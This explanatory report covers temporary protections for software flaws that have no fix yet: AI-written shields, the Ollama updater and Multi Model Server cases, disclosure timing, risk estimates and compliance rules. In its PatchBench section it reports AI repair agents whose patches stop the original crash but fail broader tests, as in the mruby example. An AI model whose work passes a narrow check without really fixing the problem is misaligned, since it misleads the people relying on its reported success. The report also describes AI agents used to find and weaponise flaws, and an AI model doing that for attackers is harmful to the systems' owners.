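| Old or unsupported software | Can protect it without changing the server | Can protect it if the server meets these requirements |
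| Removing a faulty one | Once, at the filter | On every machine that has it |

A filter may read a request differently from the program it protects, and an attacker can exploit the difference. The Java4Shell shield left less room for this because it ran inside the application and checked the data at the decoder that was about to use it. For a small website on PHP 7, a filter is still more realistic, because the owner can often add one without touching the server.

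### How well AI agents repair source code

The best evidence on whether AI-written protection works comes from tests of permanent fixes. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 repair tasks from 32 real C and C++ projects. The agents included the top three from AIxCC, an AI security competition, and commercial ones such as Codex and Claude Code.

The researchers suspected that earlier tests were too easy. Those tests often ran a single input that used to crash the program and counted the flaw as fixed if the program no longer crashed. On an older set of public vulnerabilities, about a quarter of the agents' patches were so close to the developers' patches that the models had probably memorised the originals. To make copying harder, PatchBench moves old flaws into newer versions of the same programs and alters the surrounding code. It also uses only flaws whose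 proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report.

Each patch then has to pass three kinds of test, which the top three agents found progressively harder:

| What the patch has to do | Tasks passed by the top three agents |
|---|---|
| Stop the original crashing input | Over 97% |
| Stop other inputs that trigger the same flaw | 75–82% |
| Also keep the program working normally | About half |

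Across all 11 agents, the single-input test overstated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent, and a larger budget made little difference. Because the researchers chose flaws that are hard to locate, these figures probably understate how well the agents would do on ordinary flaws.

One example from the older test set shows how a patch can pass and still be wrong. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler sometimes failed to pack a function's inputs into a list, and another part of the program crashed when it tried to read that list. The developers corrected the compiler, while the agent added a check where the program crashed. The agent's check stopped the reported crash but left other functions open to the same problem. Some inputs that passed the check also made the program give wrong answers without warning.

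### What carries over to shields

Unlike a source-code patch, a virtual patch is supposed to leave the underlying mistake in place. A check at the point of the crash could have been good temporary protection for mruby if the agent had added it to every function that an attacker could use. Some patches that fail PatchBench might therefore be acceptable for three weeks.

Shields are also easier to withdraw than patches. If monitoring shows that a shield would have refused 200 genuine customers, the operator can withdraw it before it blocks anyone. By contrast, a patch may change a program's output for months before anyone notices.

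In other respects a shield may be harder to write. The agent has to find a suitable hook or function, often before any developer has published a fix it could learn from. PatchBench's extra crashing inputs came from automated testing, whereas real attackers can study a shield and look for a way around it. The benchmark's programs were also written in C and C++, so the scores may not hold for eBPF, which has its own restrictions, or for Java bytecode.

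OpenAI's account of the Java4Shell test describes one attempted exploit, so the weakness of testing with a single attack applies here too. The test is close to the one that PatchBench's best agents passed over 97% of the time. PHP2Shell shows why testing needs more than one attack. After Calif reported its attack on 11 August, researchers took another five weeks to find the other routes reported before the fix. A shield written and tested against Calif's attack alone could have passed in August and failed against the one OpenAI reported in September.

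Before relying on an AI-written shield, an operator should therefore ask for tests with several different exploits, preferably including some that the agent did not see while writing it. The operator also needs to replay a realistic sample of normal traffic, including rare but important work such as large uploads and month-end reports. If the developers can't supply the exploits, it is safer to treat the shield as an extra layer of protection and keep the server off the public internet until the fix is installed.

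## Ollama and AWS Multi Model Server: when the fix is late or will never come

On 27 January 2026, the security company Striga reported two flaws in the Windows updater of Ollama, a program for running language models on a personal computer. For more than three months, users had no fix and no date for one. In late October, Amazon disclosed two flaws in Multi Model Server, a program it no longer supports, and told users to move to other software because it planned no fix. The more serious flaw, CVE-2026-115812, has a severity score of 9.8.

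A measure that is good enough for three weeks may not be good enough for a year. If there is a 1% chance each week that somebody undoes a protective setting, the chance that it has happened is 3% after three weeks and 41% after a year. Operators who don't know when a fix will come therefore need measures that keep working without anyone's attention. They also need to set their own date for reviewing those measures, because the vendor hasn't given a date for the fix.

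### What was wrong with Ollama's updater

Ollama for Windows downloads and installs its own updates. Before running a downloaded file, an updater should check the file's digital signature, which shows who made it. According to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama's auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*, the Windows version had a function for this check, but it did nothing (CVE-2026-42248). The macOS version checked signatures properly.

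The updater also used text from the update server's reply to decide where to save the file (CVE-2026-42249). Whoever controlled the reply could make Ollama save a program in the Startup folder, where Windows would run it every time the user logged in.

The hard part for an attacker is controlling the reply, which would require breaking into Ollama's update servers, changing settings on the victim's computer, or intercepting the connection with a forged certificate. Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, describes interception as well within reach on hotel and conference Wi-Fi, but doesn't mention the need for a forged certificate, which makes it considerably harder. The Hacker News gives both flaws a score of 7.7.

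Restricting Ollama's port, as operators did with LMCache, doesn't help. As Hartmann points out, Ollama itself connects to the update server, so the attack doesn't need an open port.

### A late fix with no security label

Striga wrote to Ollama's address for security reports and got no reply. One maintainer acknowledged the report from a personal email address, then stopped answering. After five weeks, CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, took over coordination. It published a notice on 29 April, just after Striga's 90-day deadline. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5530* (2026) describes another Ollama flaw whose finder contacted the vendor and heard nothing.

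CERT Polska (2026) listed versions 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 as vulnerable and warned that it had not tested others. Striga then found the same code in every release up to 0.22.0. A scanner that used only CERT Polska's range would have reported version 0.20 as safe.

Ollama's developers added a fix to the source code on 11 May, 12 days after the notice, and released it in version 0.23.3. The Windows updater now accepts only files signed by Ollama Inc. and saves them only in its own folder. The release notes, reproduced in Repo One's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, list the fix only as "app: harden update flows". By 21 November Ollama had reached version 0.40.17, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), so the flaws remain only on computers that have missed about six months of updates.

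### Switching off the updater

While there was no fix, Striga co-founder Bartłomiej Dmitruk advised users to turn off "Auto-download updates" in Ollama's settings, which prevents Ollama from saving the attacker's file. He also suggested removing Ollama's shortcut from the Startup folder so that Ollama could not silently install an update at login.

The setting exists only in version 0.17.1 and later. For older versions, and for companies whose employees might turn the setting back on, Hartmann recommended a firewall rule that blocks the part of Ollama that fetches updates. Models still work with the rule in place, and users can download new ones.

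Both measures also stop genuine updates, including the one that repairs the updater. Someone who blocked the updater on a version before 0.17.1 would have missed the fix for Bleeding Llama too, unless they installed it another way.

Users can avoid the updater by updating by hand, which Ollama's *FAQ* says they can do by downloading the latest version. Before running the installer, they can look in its file properties for a valid signature from Ollama Inc., a check the updater skipped. A company can download and check the installer once, then send it to all its computers.

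Users should install the fixed version before turning automatic updates back on. Otherwise, the faulty updater will download the fix, and an attacker could replace that download like any other.

They also need a way to know when the fix is out. Hartmann advised keeping automatic downloads off until Ollama published a fix that named the two CVE numbers, but the entry in the 0.23.3 release notes names neither. Anyone who followed this advice literally could still have had automatic downloads off in November. A monthly reminder to install the newest version by hand would have worked better, because it doesn't depend on how the developers describe their changes.

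### Multi Model Server's flaws

Multi Model Server runs several machine-learning models in one program. thenote.app's *AWS Latest Bulletins 中文* (2026), a Chinese digest of Amazon's security bulletins, reports that Amazon made the source code read-only on 20 November 2025. Every release is affected, including 1.1.11. The software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates the last code change to May 2024.

CVE-2026-115812 is a flaw in how the server unpacks model archives. An archive combines many files into one and records where each belongs. The server should check that every file ends up inside the intended folder, but a malicious archive can place a file elsewhere on the machine. If that file replaces one the server later runs, the attacker's code runs with all the server process's permissions.

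Operators add and remove models through a management interface that requires no login. AWS Labs' *Management API* says the interface uses port 8081 and accepts connections only from the same machine by default. If an operator has opened it to the network, anyone who can connect can ask the server to load an archive. The other flaw, CVE-2026-115813, affects model downloads and can make the server send requests to unintended destinations, possibly including internal systems that the attacker can't contact directly.

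By contrast, Amazon still supports its Deep Java Library. To fix a flaw in it, AWS (2026) released version 0.37.0 and told users to accept data only from trusted sources until they could upgrade. Operators of Multi Model Server can take similar precautions, but no fixed version is coming.

An operator could correct the unpacking code in a private copy, and one of the program's 231 forks on GitHub may already contain a correction. Either would be another temporary measure because it would fix only the known flaws, and the only permanent remedy for an abandoned program is to stop using it.

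### Finding every copy

The operator can search installed Python packages and container images for the name `multi-model-server`. The search should include images that are not running, since someone may start one later. The operator doesn't need to sort the results by version.

Scanning the network for port 8081 is less reliable because it misses servers that accept only local connections and also finds TorchServe, a similar program that uses the same port. Copies of Multi Model Server may also be part of larger systems. For example, the deployment company TrueFoundry has instructions for running the server on its platform. Amazon's "multi-model endpoints" are a separate service despite the name, but customers can supply their own containers for them, and those containers are worth searching.

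Operators may find other abandoned programs in the process. The CVE catalogue marks some flaws "Unsupported When Assigned", as in the GCVE (2026) record of a flaw in an old D-Link router. An operator who finds this label on a flaw in a product should plan to replace the product instead of waiting for a patch.

### Protecting the server until it closes

The management port should accept only local connections, and the operator should test this from another machine. If nobody adds models while the server is running, the operator can block the port completely.

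Closing the port doesn't protect a server that loads a harmful archive at startup. The example command in SourcePulse's *multi-model-server by awslabs* fetches a model from a web address when the server starts. Operators who copied that pattern depend on whoever controls the address to serve a safe model.

Model archives also contain code that the server runs to prepare data and produce answers, so a stranger's archive would be dangerous even if the server unpacked it correctly. The operator should load only archives built by the company's own staff, store them locally, and record a digital fingerprint of each to detect changes. The server then no longer needs to download models, so a firewall can block its outgoing connections, which also limits CVE-2026-115813. Running the server under an account that can write only to the model folder would stop an archive from replacing most other files.

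### Choosing a replacement and a date

TorchServe would be only a short-term replacement, though its similar management interface may make it look like the easiest one. PyTorch's *Management API* warns that nobody actively maintains TorchServe and that no security patches are planned. NVIDIA's Triton is another candidate, and AWS's *Custom Containers Contract for Multi-Model Endpoints* names it as the only option for endpoints that use GPUs.

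To move a model to a new server, developers have to adapt the function in its archive that prepares the input, runs the model and formats the result. They should then send the same saved requests to the old and new servers and compare the responses.

When Amazon closes one of its own cloud services, it typically gives customers 12 months to leave, according to AWS (2025). That is too long to keep running a server with a published critical flaw. However, a company that had started a 12-month move when Amazon archived the code would have been due to finish on 20 November 2026, about four weeks after the flaws became public. It makes sense to start the move when support ends, because the first serious flaw may come much later and leave little time to finish.

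An invented parcel company that learned of the flaws in October and has six models to move might use this schedule:

| Deadline | Step | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Close port 8081 on the known servers | A connection from another machine fails |
| Day 2 | Load only the company's own archives | No web addresses remain in the startup settings |
| Day 7 | Find every copy | Each copy has a named person responsible for it |
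| Day 45 | Move the six models | Both servers give matching answers |
| Day 60 | Shut down the old servers and delete their images | A search for the package finds nothing |

The company should decide on day 1 what happens if one model isn't ready by day 60. If the model only estimates delivery times, customers can do without it for a week. Without such a decision, the company may keep the old server running for another year just for the last model.

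### Whether to publish a flaw before there is a fix

The setting that turns off Ollama's automatic downloads came out on 24 February, but CERT Polska didn't publish its notice until 29 April. For about two months, users could have protected themselves but didn't know they needed to. For operators, this is the best argument for publication, since nobody will switch off a useful feature because of a flaw they haven't heard of.

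Unannounced fixes cause a similar problem. Hartmann reports that Ollama fixed Bleeding Llama on 24 February without mentioning security in the release notes. The flaw did not get a CVE number until 28 April, so scanners that rely on those numbers could not detect it for two months.

However, publication protects only the people who hear about it. Many people run Ollama on a laptop and rely on automatic updates because they don't want to follow security news. After 29 April, these users were no safer, and attackers knew where to look for the vulnerability.

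Vendors argue that they need more time, and their workload has grown. *Update Windows* (Arntz, 2026) reports that Microsoft's October 2026 updates fixed a record 1,413 vulnerabilities. In *AWS Continuum brings AI models to code vulnerability management* (Help Net Security, 2026), AWS executive Chet Kapoor says that models able to find flaws are creating an "exponentially increasing backlog". A vendor may reasonably want to fix a worse flaw first, and a rushed fix can fail, as Amazon's first fix for AgentCore did.

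This is a good reason to give more time to a vendor that answers and explains the delay. It does little to excuse Ollama's developers, who stopped replying and then produced a fix within two weeks of publication. The timing suggests that the work didn't need 90 days, though it doesn't prove that publication prompted the fix.

Researchers set disclosure deadlines because a vendor could otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely by ignoring their reports. Researchers also benefit from the publicity, so it helps if a coordinator with less to gain, such as CERT Polska, is involved in deciding when to publish.

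Keeping a flaw secret offers less protection now that attackers can use AI to find it themselves. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes an attack in September 2026 on MONAI Label, an open-source program for AI-assisted medical imaging. The attackers' AI agents took about 11 minutes to find an unknown flaw that let them write files anywhere on the server, and later used it to take full control of the machine. Amazon, which investigated, found no earlier public mention of the flaw. But AI also helps attackers who start from a published description, so faster attacks are an argument both for publishing flaws and for keeping them secret.

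How long to wait before publishing an unfixed flaw depends largely on whether operators can act on the news. Ollama's users had to change one setting to protect themselves, which makes publication after 90 days easy to defend. If the only protection were to shut down a hospital's booking system, the case for waiting longer would be stronger, provided the vendor was working on a fix. However, CERT Polska's notice explained both flaws in technical detail but left out the workaround, which was the part most users needed.

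The case for publishing was stronger with Multi Model Server, because waiting would not have produced a fix. Amazon also can't contact everyone who has downloaded an open-source program, so a public notice was the only way to reach many of them. But any server still running will have a publicly known flaw for as long as it stays in use.

Amazon could have reduced that burden by publishing a final fix, as PHP's developers did for some versions they no longer supported. This might have encouraged some operators to put off moving, but some will put it off anyway, and they now have no fix.

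## Judging the risk that remains

An operator who keeps Multi Model Server running behind a closed port has reduced the risk but not removed it. The remaining risk, called residual risk, combines the chance that somebody still exploits the flaw with the harm they would do. Nobody can measure it exactly, but the answers to five questions are usually enough to decide whether to keep a server running, add another measure or switch it off.

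A hypothetical architecture firm has a model server with a flaw scored 9.8. Anyone who can connect to the server can run commands on it, and somebody has published a working attack. The vendor expects to release a fix in about a month. The firm's firewall now lets only ten machines connect, and a filter rejects the published attack.

| Question | The firm's answer |
|---|---|
| Who can still reach the flaw? | The ten permitted machines, and anyone who takes one over |
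| Which attack routes does the control cover? | The filter covers the import page, but nobody has checked the administrative port |
| What would an attacker gain? | The models, and a key that opens the whole archive of drawings |
| How long must the control last? | A month, if the vendor is on time |
| How would anyone notice if it failed? | A daily test from an eleventh machine, which the firewall should refuse |

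Based on its written answers, the firm should use the same afternoon to check the administrative port and replace the key with one that opens only the drawings the server needs. CERT/CC also tells operators to consider a measure's side effects. If the firewall kept half the architects from working for a month, the firm might reasonably accept more risk.

### Why a 9.8 flaw still scores above 8

CVSS 3.1 lets operators rescore a flaw for their own network by changing some of the values in its formula. When an attack affects only the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of an impact part and an exploitability part, rounded up to one decimal place:

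```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − 0.56)³) = 5.87
exploitability = 8.22 × reach × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85
```

The value 0.56 stands for a high loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and here all three losses are high. The 0.77 means that the attack is straightforward, and the two values of 0.85 mean that the attacker needs no account and no help from a user. Restricting access changes only the value for reach:

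| Who can reach the flaw | Reach | Exploitability | Impact | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any machine over a network | 0.85 | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.76 | 9.8 |
| Adjacent machines | 0.62 | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.71 | 8.8 |
| Local users | 0.55 | 2.52 | 5.87 | 8.39 | 8.4 |

"Adjacent" means the attacker has to be on the same local network or a similarly closed one. "Local" means the attacker can already run something on the machine. If they also need an ordinary account on it, the score falls to 7.8.

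The score barely moves because an intruder can still do as much damage as before, which keeps the impact part at 5.87. Reach affects only the exploitability part, which started at 3.89. Limiting the damage lowers the score more. If the firm could reduce all three losses from high to low, for example with a sandbox that contains no secrets, the flaw would score 7.3 even on an open network.

A filter is harder to score, because CVSS has no value for a measure that blocks nine attacks in ten. An operator could argue that the filter makes the attack more complex, which would give 8.1, but a good filter and a mediocre one would both get that score.

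The CVSS score also doesn't depend on the number of adjacent machines, so the flaw scores 8.8 whether the firewall permits ten machines or a thousand. Suppose each permitted machine independently has a 0.5% chance of being under an attacker's control at some point during the month. The chance that at least one is compromised is then about 5% with ten machines and over 99% with a thousand.

CVSS measures severity, meaning how easy the attack is technically and how much damage it does. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people try it and whether they can find the server. For example, the Drupal flaw that Miggo's team studied had a CVSS score of only 6.5, but Drupal's own risk score for it reached 23 out of 25 once attempts to exploit it began, according to the security company Penligent.

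The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and the estimate changes as new evidence comes in, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to "patch smarter"*. But an EPSS score describes the flaw in general. The architecture firm's server could be safe behind its firewall while attackers use the same flaw all over the internet, so the firm still needs its own estimate.

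### A simple estimate of the probability

The estimate needs three numbers. The first, r, is how many successful attacks per day an unprotected server would suffer on average. The second, e, is the share of those attacks that the control blocks, and t is the number of days until the permanent fix. The attacks that still get through arrive at a rate of r(1 − e) per day. If they arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of getting through the whole period without one is exp(−r(1 − e)t), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of at least one break-in is therefore:

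```
P = 1 − exp(−r(1 − e)t)
```

Suppose r is 0.05, meaning one attack would succeed every 20 days without the control, and the control blocks 90% of these attacks. Both values are invented. LMCache's users waited at most nine days after the disclosure for a fixed version. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) cites a Verizon report's median of 43 days to fully resolve a vulnerability.

| Days until the fix | No control | Control blocks 90% |
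|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36% | 4% |
| 30 | 78% | 14% |
| 43 | 88% | 19% |

Ninety days with the control carry the same risk as nine days without it. An operator can therefore calculate how long to rely on the control from the risk it will accept. If the architecture firm accepts at most a 5% chance of a break-in, it can rely on this control for about ten days. To wait a month for the vendor's fix, it would need either a second control or a single control that blocks about 97% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

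The weak point is r, which hardly anyone knows. An operator can try values ten times lower and ten times higher to see whether the decision changes:

| Successful attacks per day if unprotected | 30 days, no control | 30 days, control blocks 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 14% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 14% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 78% |

A filter that is good enough for an obscure server may be useless for a popular program on the open internet. If the operator can't tell which case applies, it is safer to choose a measure that works in every case, such as taking the server off the internet.

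The value of e is also easy to misjudge. A filter's log counts requests, but an attacker can keep changing a request until one gets through, as with prompt injection. So e should be the share of attackers who give up or never find a way through, which can be much lower than the share of requests the filter blocks.

P also doesn't measure how much harm a break-in would do. A 14% chance of a break-in may be intolerable if the firm's server holds a key to every drawing, but the firm could probably accept it if the key opens only twenty drawings that are already public.

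### What a second control adds

If one control lets through 10% of attacks and a second, independent control lets through 10% of those, only 1% get past both. With r at 0.05 attacks per day, adding the second control cuts the chance of a break-in over 30 days from 14% to 1.5%.

Controls are rarely independent. The same administrator may have configured both, or both may run on one machine. Two login checks that relied on the address Starlette rebuilt, for example, could both have failed because of BadHost. Suppose a shared cause disables both controls 5% of the time, and that they work as described for the remaining 95%:

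```
0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595
```

About 6% of attacks now get through, six times as many as before, nearly all of them while both controls are down. Over 30 days, the chance of a break-in is about 9%. Improving either control from 90% to 99% would hardly help, because the shared failure alone lets 5% through. The operator would do better to find the shared cause or add a measure that depends on something else. For the architecture firm, a key that opens fewer drawings still limits the damage when the firewall and the filter have both failed.

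Several servers can also depend on one control. Help Net Security's *Astelia blocks attack paths to vulnerabilities without waiting for patches* describes a product that places a filter rule at a network point shared by many attack routes. The rule protects every vulnerable server behind that point and is easy to withdraw. This saves a lot of work in an emergency, but a mistake in the rule exposes all of those servers at once, so an operator with fifty servers behind it should not treat them as fifty independent risks of 4%.

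### Attacks do not arrive at a steady rate

The formula assumes that a server is in as much danger on the first day as on the ninth. Fastly's daily figures for CVE-2026-82329 show how wrong this can be. The flaw, scored 9.8, was in Artifactory, a JFrog product in which companies store the software they build. It let a stranger get administrator access with a single request.

| Date in 2026 | Attempts that Fastly saw |
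|---|---|
| 28 August (disclosure) | None |
| 29–30 August | Single digits |
| 31 August | About 75,000, of which some 73,000 came from security testers |
| 1 September | About 171,000, after an exploit became public |
| 2 September | About 406,000 |

Attackers made roughly 579,000 attempts over the six days, not counting those by the testers. Less than half a percent came in the first four days, compared with the two thirds expected at a steady rate.

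These figures are for attempts, not successful break-ins. Attempts more than doubled between 1 and 2 September, but a server's chance of a break-in did not necessarily rise as much. Individual machines tried thousands of addresses each, and much of the traffic on 2 September went to targets that the attackers had not checked for Artifactory. Still, almost all of the danger clearly came after the exploit was public, so an operator who had a filter rule working by the evening of 31 August had it in place for nearly all of that danger.

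Other operators had less time. Attackers went after a flaw in the inference server LMDeploy within about 12 hours, and one in Langflow within 20. In a controlled test, Goldman's team at Miggo turned Drupal's May patch into a working attack in 51 minutes. Miggo's *The Death of Patch First* explains that Drupal had announced the release more than 48 hours ahead, so Claude was already monitoring for the patch when it came out. There were five failed attempts before the attack worked, and the computing cost less than $10. Other people published exploit code the next day, and according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-9082*, Drupal confirmed real attack attempts on 22 May, two days after the patch.

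An attack can therefore be possible within 51 minutes, and Drupal had confirmed one within two days. Operators should plan for the shorter time if a flaw is valuable enough for someone to prepare in advance. Defenders can also learn from a patch quickly. After a 2019 Drupal release, Cloudflare (2019) identified the type of flaw within 15 minutes and had filter rules running well before it saw real attacks.

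The formula still works with a changing rate if the operator adds up r(1 − e) for each day instead of multiplying one value by t. In each of the invented cases below, an unprotected server has a 36% chance of a break-in over nine days, and only the timing of the attacks differs. After four days, the operator switches on a control that blocks 90% of attacks.

| When the attacks come | Rate on days 1–4 | Rate on days 5–9 | Chance of a break-in |
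|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly late, as with Artifactory | 0.01 a day | 0.082 a day | 8% |
| Steadily | 0.05 a day | 0.05 a day | 20% |
| Mostly early, as with Langflow | 0.1 a day | 0.01 a day | 33% |

A control that comes after four days still helps a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the last. Operators can't know in advance which case they face. The publication of a working exploit is the best warning that the rate is about to rise, so operators who have put off a measure should apply it then.

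### Time to mitigate and time to patch

Goldman describes two companies that both take four days to install a patch. If we assume r is 0.05, the company that leaves the flaw exposed throughout has an 18% chance of a break-in. If the other company adds a control after four hours that blocks 90% of attacks, its chance is about 3%.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of AI*, an article on a security vendor's blog, argues that companies should measure their mean time to mitigate instead of their mean time to patch, because attackers now move faster than any company can test an update. The first hours do matter most when attacks come early. But measuring only the time to mitigate gives a company no reason to install the patch once a temporary control is in place, and that control grows riskier the longer it stays there.

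The same article predicts a mean time to exploitation of one minute by next year and concludes that half of all exploits will come sooner than that, which would follow from a median but not necessarily from a mean. The difference also matters when defenders report their mitigation times. A company that mitigates 99 flaws in an hour each and leaves one exposed for 60 days has a median of one hour and a mean of about 15 hours. Readers can't tell from either figure that one flaw was exposed for two months, so the company should also report its slowest case.

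In his column for SC Media, Goldman recommends tracking both times. He would start the clock when credible information about a flaw arrives, even if there is no public exploit, and stop it only when the patch is in place or the company has validated a control that blocks the attack. Without validation, a company could improve its figure just by turning on a rule that doesn't block the attack.

### Checking that the control works

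A test should begin on an unprotected copy of the server. If the known exploit fails there, the operator has set up the test wrongly, and a failure against the protected server would not show that the protection works. Miggo's researchers tested Drupal this way. Their attack extracted an administrator's password hash from the old version, and the same request returned nothing after they installed the patch.

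Next, the operator runs the exploit with the control in place, from every position an attacker might hold. The architecture firm would run it from the internet, an ordinary office computer and one of the ten permitted machines. The attack may well succeed from the permitted machine if someone varies the request to get past the filter. If it does, the firm knows that its safety depends on those ten machines and can watch them more closely.

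An access restriction is easier to test than a filter. The operator doesn't need an exploit and can just try to connect from a forbidden machine to see whether the firewall refuses. Testing a filter requires variations of the attack that change the encoding, the order of the fields or the route into the program. Even if none gets through, the operator needs to have tried 29 of them to be 95% confident that the filter blocks at least 90% of attacks. That calculation treats the 29 as a random sample of what attackers will send. Real attackers look for variations that nobody tested, so the true figure may be lower.

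The operator also has to test the control with legitimate traffic, because people tend to switch off a control that stops their work. Ten ordinary requests won't reveal a problem that affects one request in a hundred, but replaying a few thousand recorded ones probably will.

Controls can stop working after they pass these tests, for example when a colleague adds a machine to the firewall's list or an update resets the filter. If an attacker would succeed 0.05 times a day, a filter that is off for a week before anyone notices adds a 30% chance of a break-in. With a daily test, the outage lasts at most about a day and adds 5%. The test should send a harmless request that the control must refuse, and alert someone if it gets through. If the filter's log contains no blocked requests, there may have been no attackers, or the filter may be switched off.

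Some attacks leave evidence that they succeeded. For Artifactory, Fastly found that a particular server reply, combined with a key identifier that only the attack uses, is strong evidence of a break-in. The reply alone is not enough, since genuine servers in the same cluster also receive it. Fastly also tells operators of exposed servers to revoke every access token issued since the disclosure.

### What to write down

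A temporary measure easily outlives the memory of why it is there. NIST's *RV.2*, part of its guidance on secure software development, suggests adding the temporary mitigation to the plan for dealing with the vulnerability until the permanent solution is available. The architecture firm's entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Flaw | The CVE number, and the name of the affected server |
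| Control | Firewall permits ten listed machines; filter rejects the published attack |
| What it depends on | All traffic passes through the firewall, and none of the ten machines is compromised |
| Owner | The network administrator, with a named deputy |
| Evidence | Date and results of the exploit test, 29 variations, and 3,000 replayed requests |
| Expiry | Ten days from now |
| If it fails | The deputy may switch the server off without asking |
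| Removal | After the fixed version withstands the exploit with the filter off; the firewall list stays |

By the expiry date, the owner must decide again, taking into account any changes, since the vendor may have postponed the fix or attacks may have begun. The control should not switch off automatically on that date, because that would reopen the flaw unnoticed. The ten days come from the firm's 5% limit. If they pass without a fix, the firm should add protection or switch the server off rather than just extend the date.

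Goldman points out that somebody must already have the authority to act when an emergency starts. An administrator who discovers on a Saturday that the filter has failed should not have to find a director before disconnecting the server.

### Whether a mitigation may stand in for the fix

An operator who has done all this may still have to answer to an auditor or regulator. Three widely used frameworks differ on whether a mitigation can replace the permanent fix.

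**PCI DSS**, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, allows a compensating control when a genuine technical or business constraint prevents an organisation from meeting a requirement. The organisation must record on a worksheet the constraint, the control, the original requirement's objective, the added risk, and how the control was validated and will be maintained. The control must provide a similar level of defence and go beyond the standard's other requirements, so a firewall that the standard already requires doesn't count. An assessor reviews the worksheet every year.

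PCI DSS gives organisations a month from a critical patch's release to install it. That deadline doesn't apply until the vendor releases a patch, so the worksheet becomes relevant only when a patch exists and the organisation can't use it. PCI DSS is therefore a poor guide to the days before a fix, but its worksheet is a good model for the record above because it requires evidence that the control works.

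**SSVC** (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) replaces a score with a series of questions. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* sets out a version for organisations that run the software. These organisations consider whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how badly an attack would affect people or the organisation's work. The answers lead to one of four priorities: defer, scheduled, out-of-cycle or immediate.

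A mitigation can change an answer and so lower the priority of a fix. Suppose exploit code is public, attackers can automate the attack, and the effect would count as "high". On a system open to the internet, the priority is out-of-cycle, meaning the operator installs the fix faster than usual, working overtime if necessary. A firewall rule that makes the exposure "controlled" lowers the priority to scheduled, so the operator can install the fix during normal maintenance.

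CERT/CC says that if a mitigation lowers the priority to "defer", the operator may not need to install the fix, though few cases in its example table qualify. Once exploit code is public and attackers can automate the attack, restricting access never lowers the priority to "defer", even when the effect would be low. The architecture firm would therefore still have to install the fix. CERT/CC also warns that a firewall rule protects a system only until somebody changes it, and it considers the analysis finished only after remediation.

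CISA (2026) issued the directive **BOD 26-04** to US federal agencies on 10 June, and civilian agencies must follow its deadlines from 7 December 2026. The deadlines depend on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that CVSS does not affect the deadlines. *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (ENKVA, 2026) adds that they are counted in calendar days. The count starts when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it, whichever comes first.

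CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadlines for all sixteen combinations of answers. These are the ones for a flaw that gives total control:

| | Exposed to the internet | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Not on CISA's list, automatable | 3 days | 60 days |
| Not on the list, not automatable | 14 days | At the next system upgrade |
| On the list, automatable | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 3 days, and check for a break-in |
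| On the list, not automatable | 3 days, and check for a break-in | 14 days |

Taking a server off the internet can thus extend an agency's deadline for installing a fix from three days to 60, whereas the flaw's CVSS score might fall only from 9.8 to 8.8. The agency must still install the fix by the later deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that CISA intends the deadlines to shift in this way.

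People disagree about whether a mitigation can satisfy the three-day deadline. Cobb (2026), in *CISA's BOD 26-04 Signals the End of Patch-Everything*, says it can. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), is more cautious. It reads CISA's answers to common questions as making the available patch the default remedy, and notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch. Cobb's employer sells software for managing mitigations, and his main example is doubtful. He says that taking the management page of Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices, off the internet moves its flaw out of the three-day group. But the Sentry flaw was on CISA's list, and ENKVA describes it as automatable and giving total control, so the deadline would have stayed at three days according to CERT/CC's table. An agency with a patch available should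 install it, and one without should ask CISA instead of relying on either reading.

Cloud providers have more freedom, since FedRAMP accepts mitigation alone for many flaws. But its rules require providers to assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider that relies on a filter to stop automated attacks must therefore test it.

The directive is weaker on attacks that start inside a network. Help Net Security reports that CISA focused on exposed systems because intruders already inside mostly use valid passwords and poor settings rather than product flaws. That may be true in general, but it fits AI clusters badly, as LMCache's unprotected port showed. Sixty days is too long for a server like that if many unrelated programs share its network.

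The last row of the table also has a gap. If an agency takes an exposed server off the internet, the deadline for an exploited flaw that attackers can't automate moves from three days to 14, and the agency no longer has to check for a break-in. It should check anyway, because attackers may have broken in while the server was exposed.
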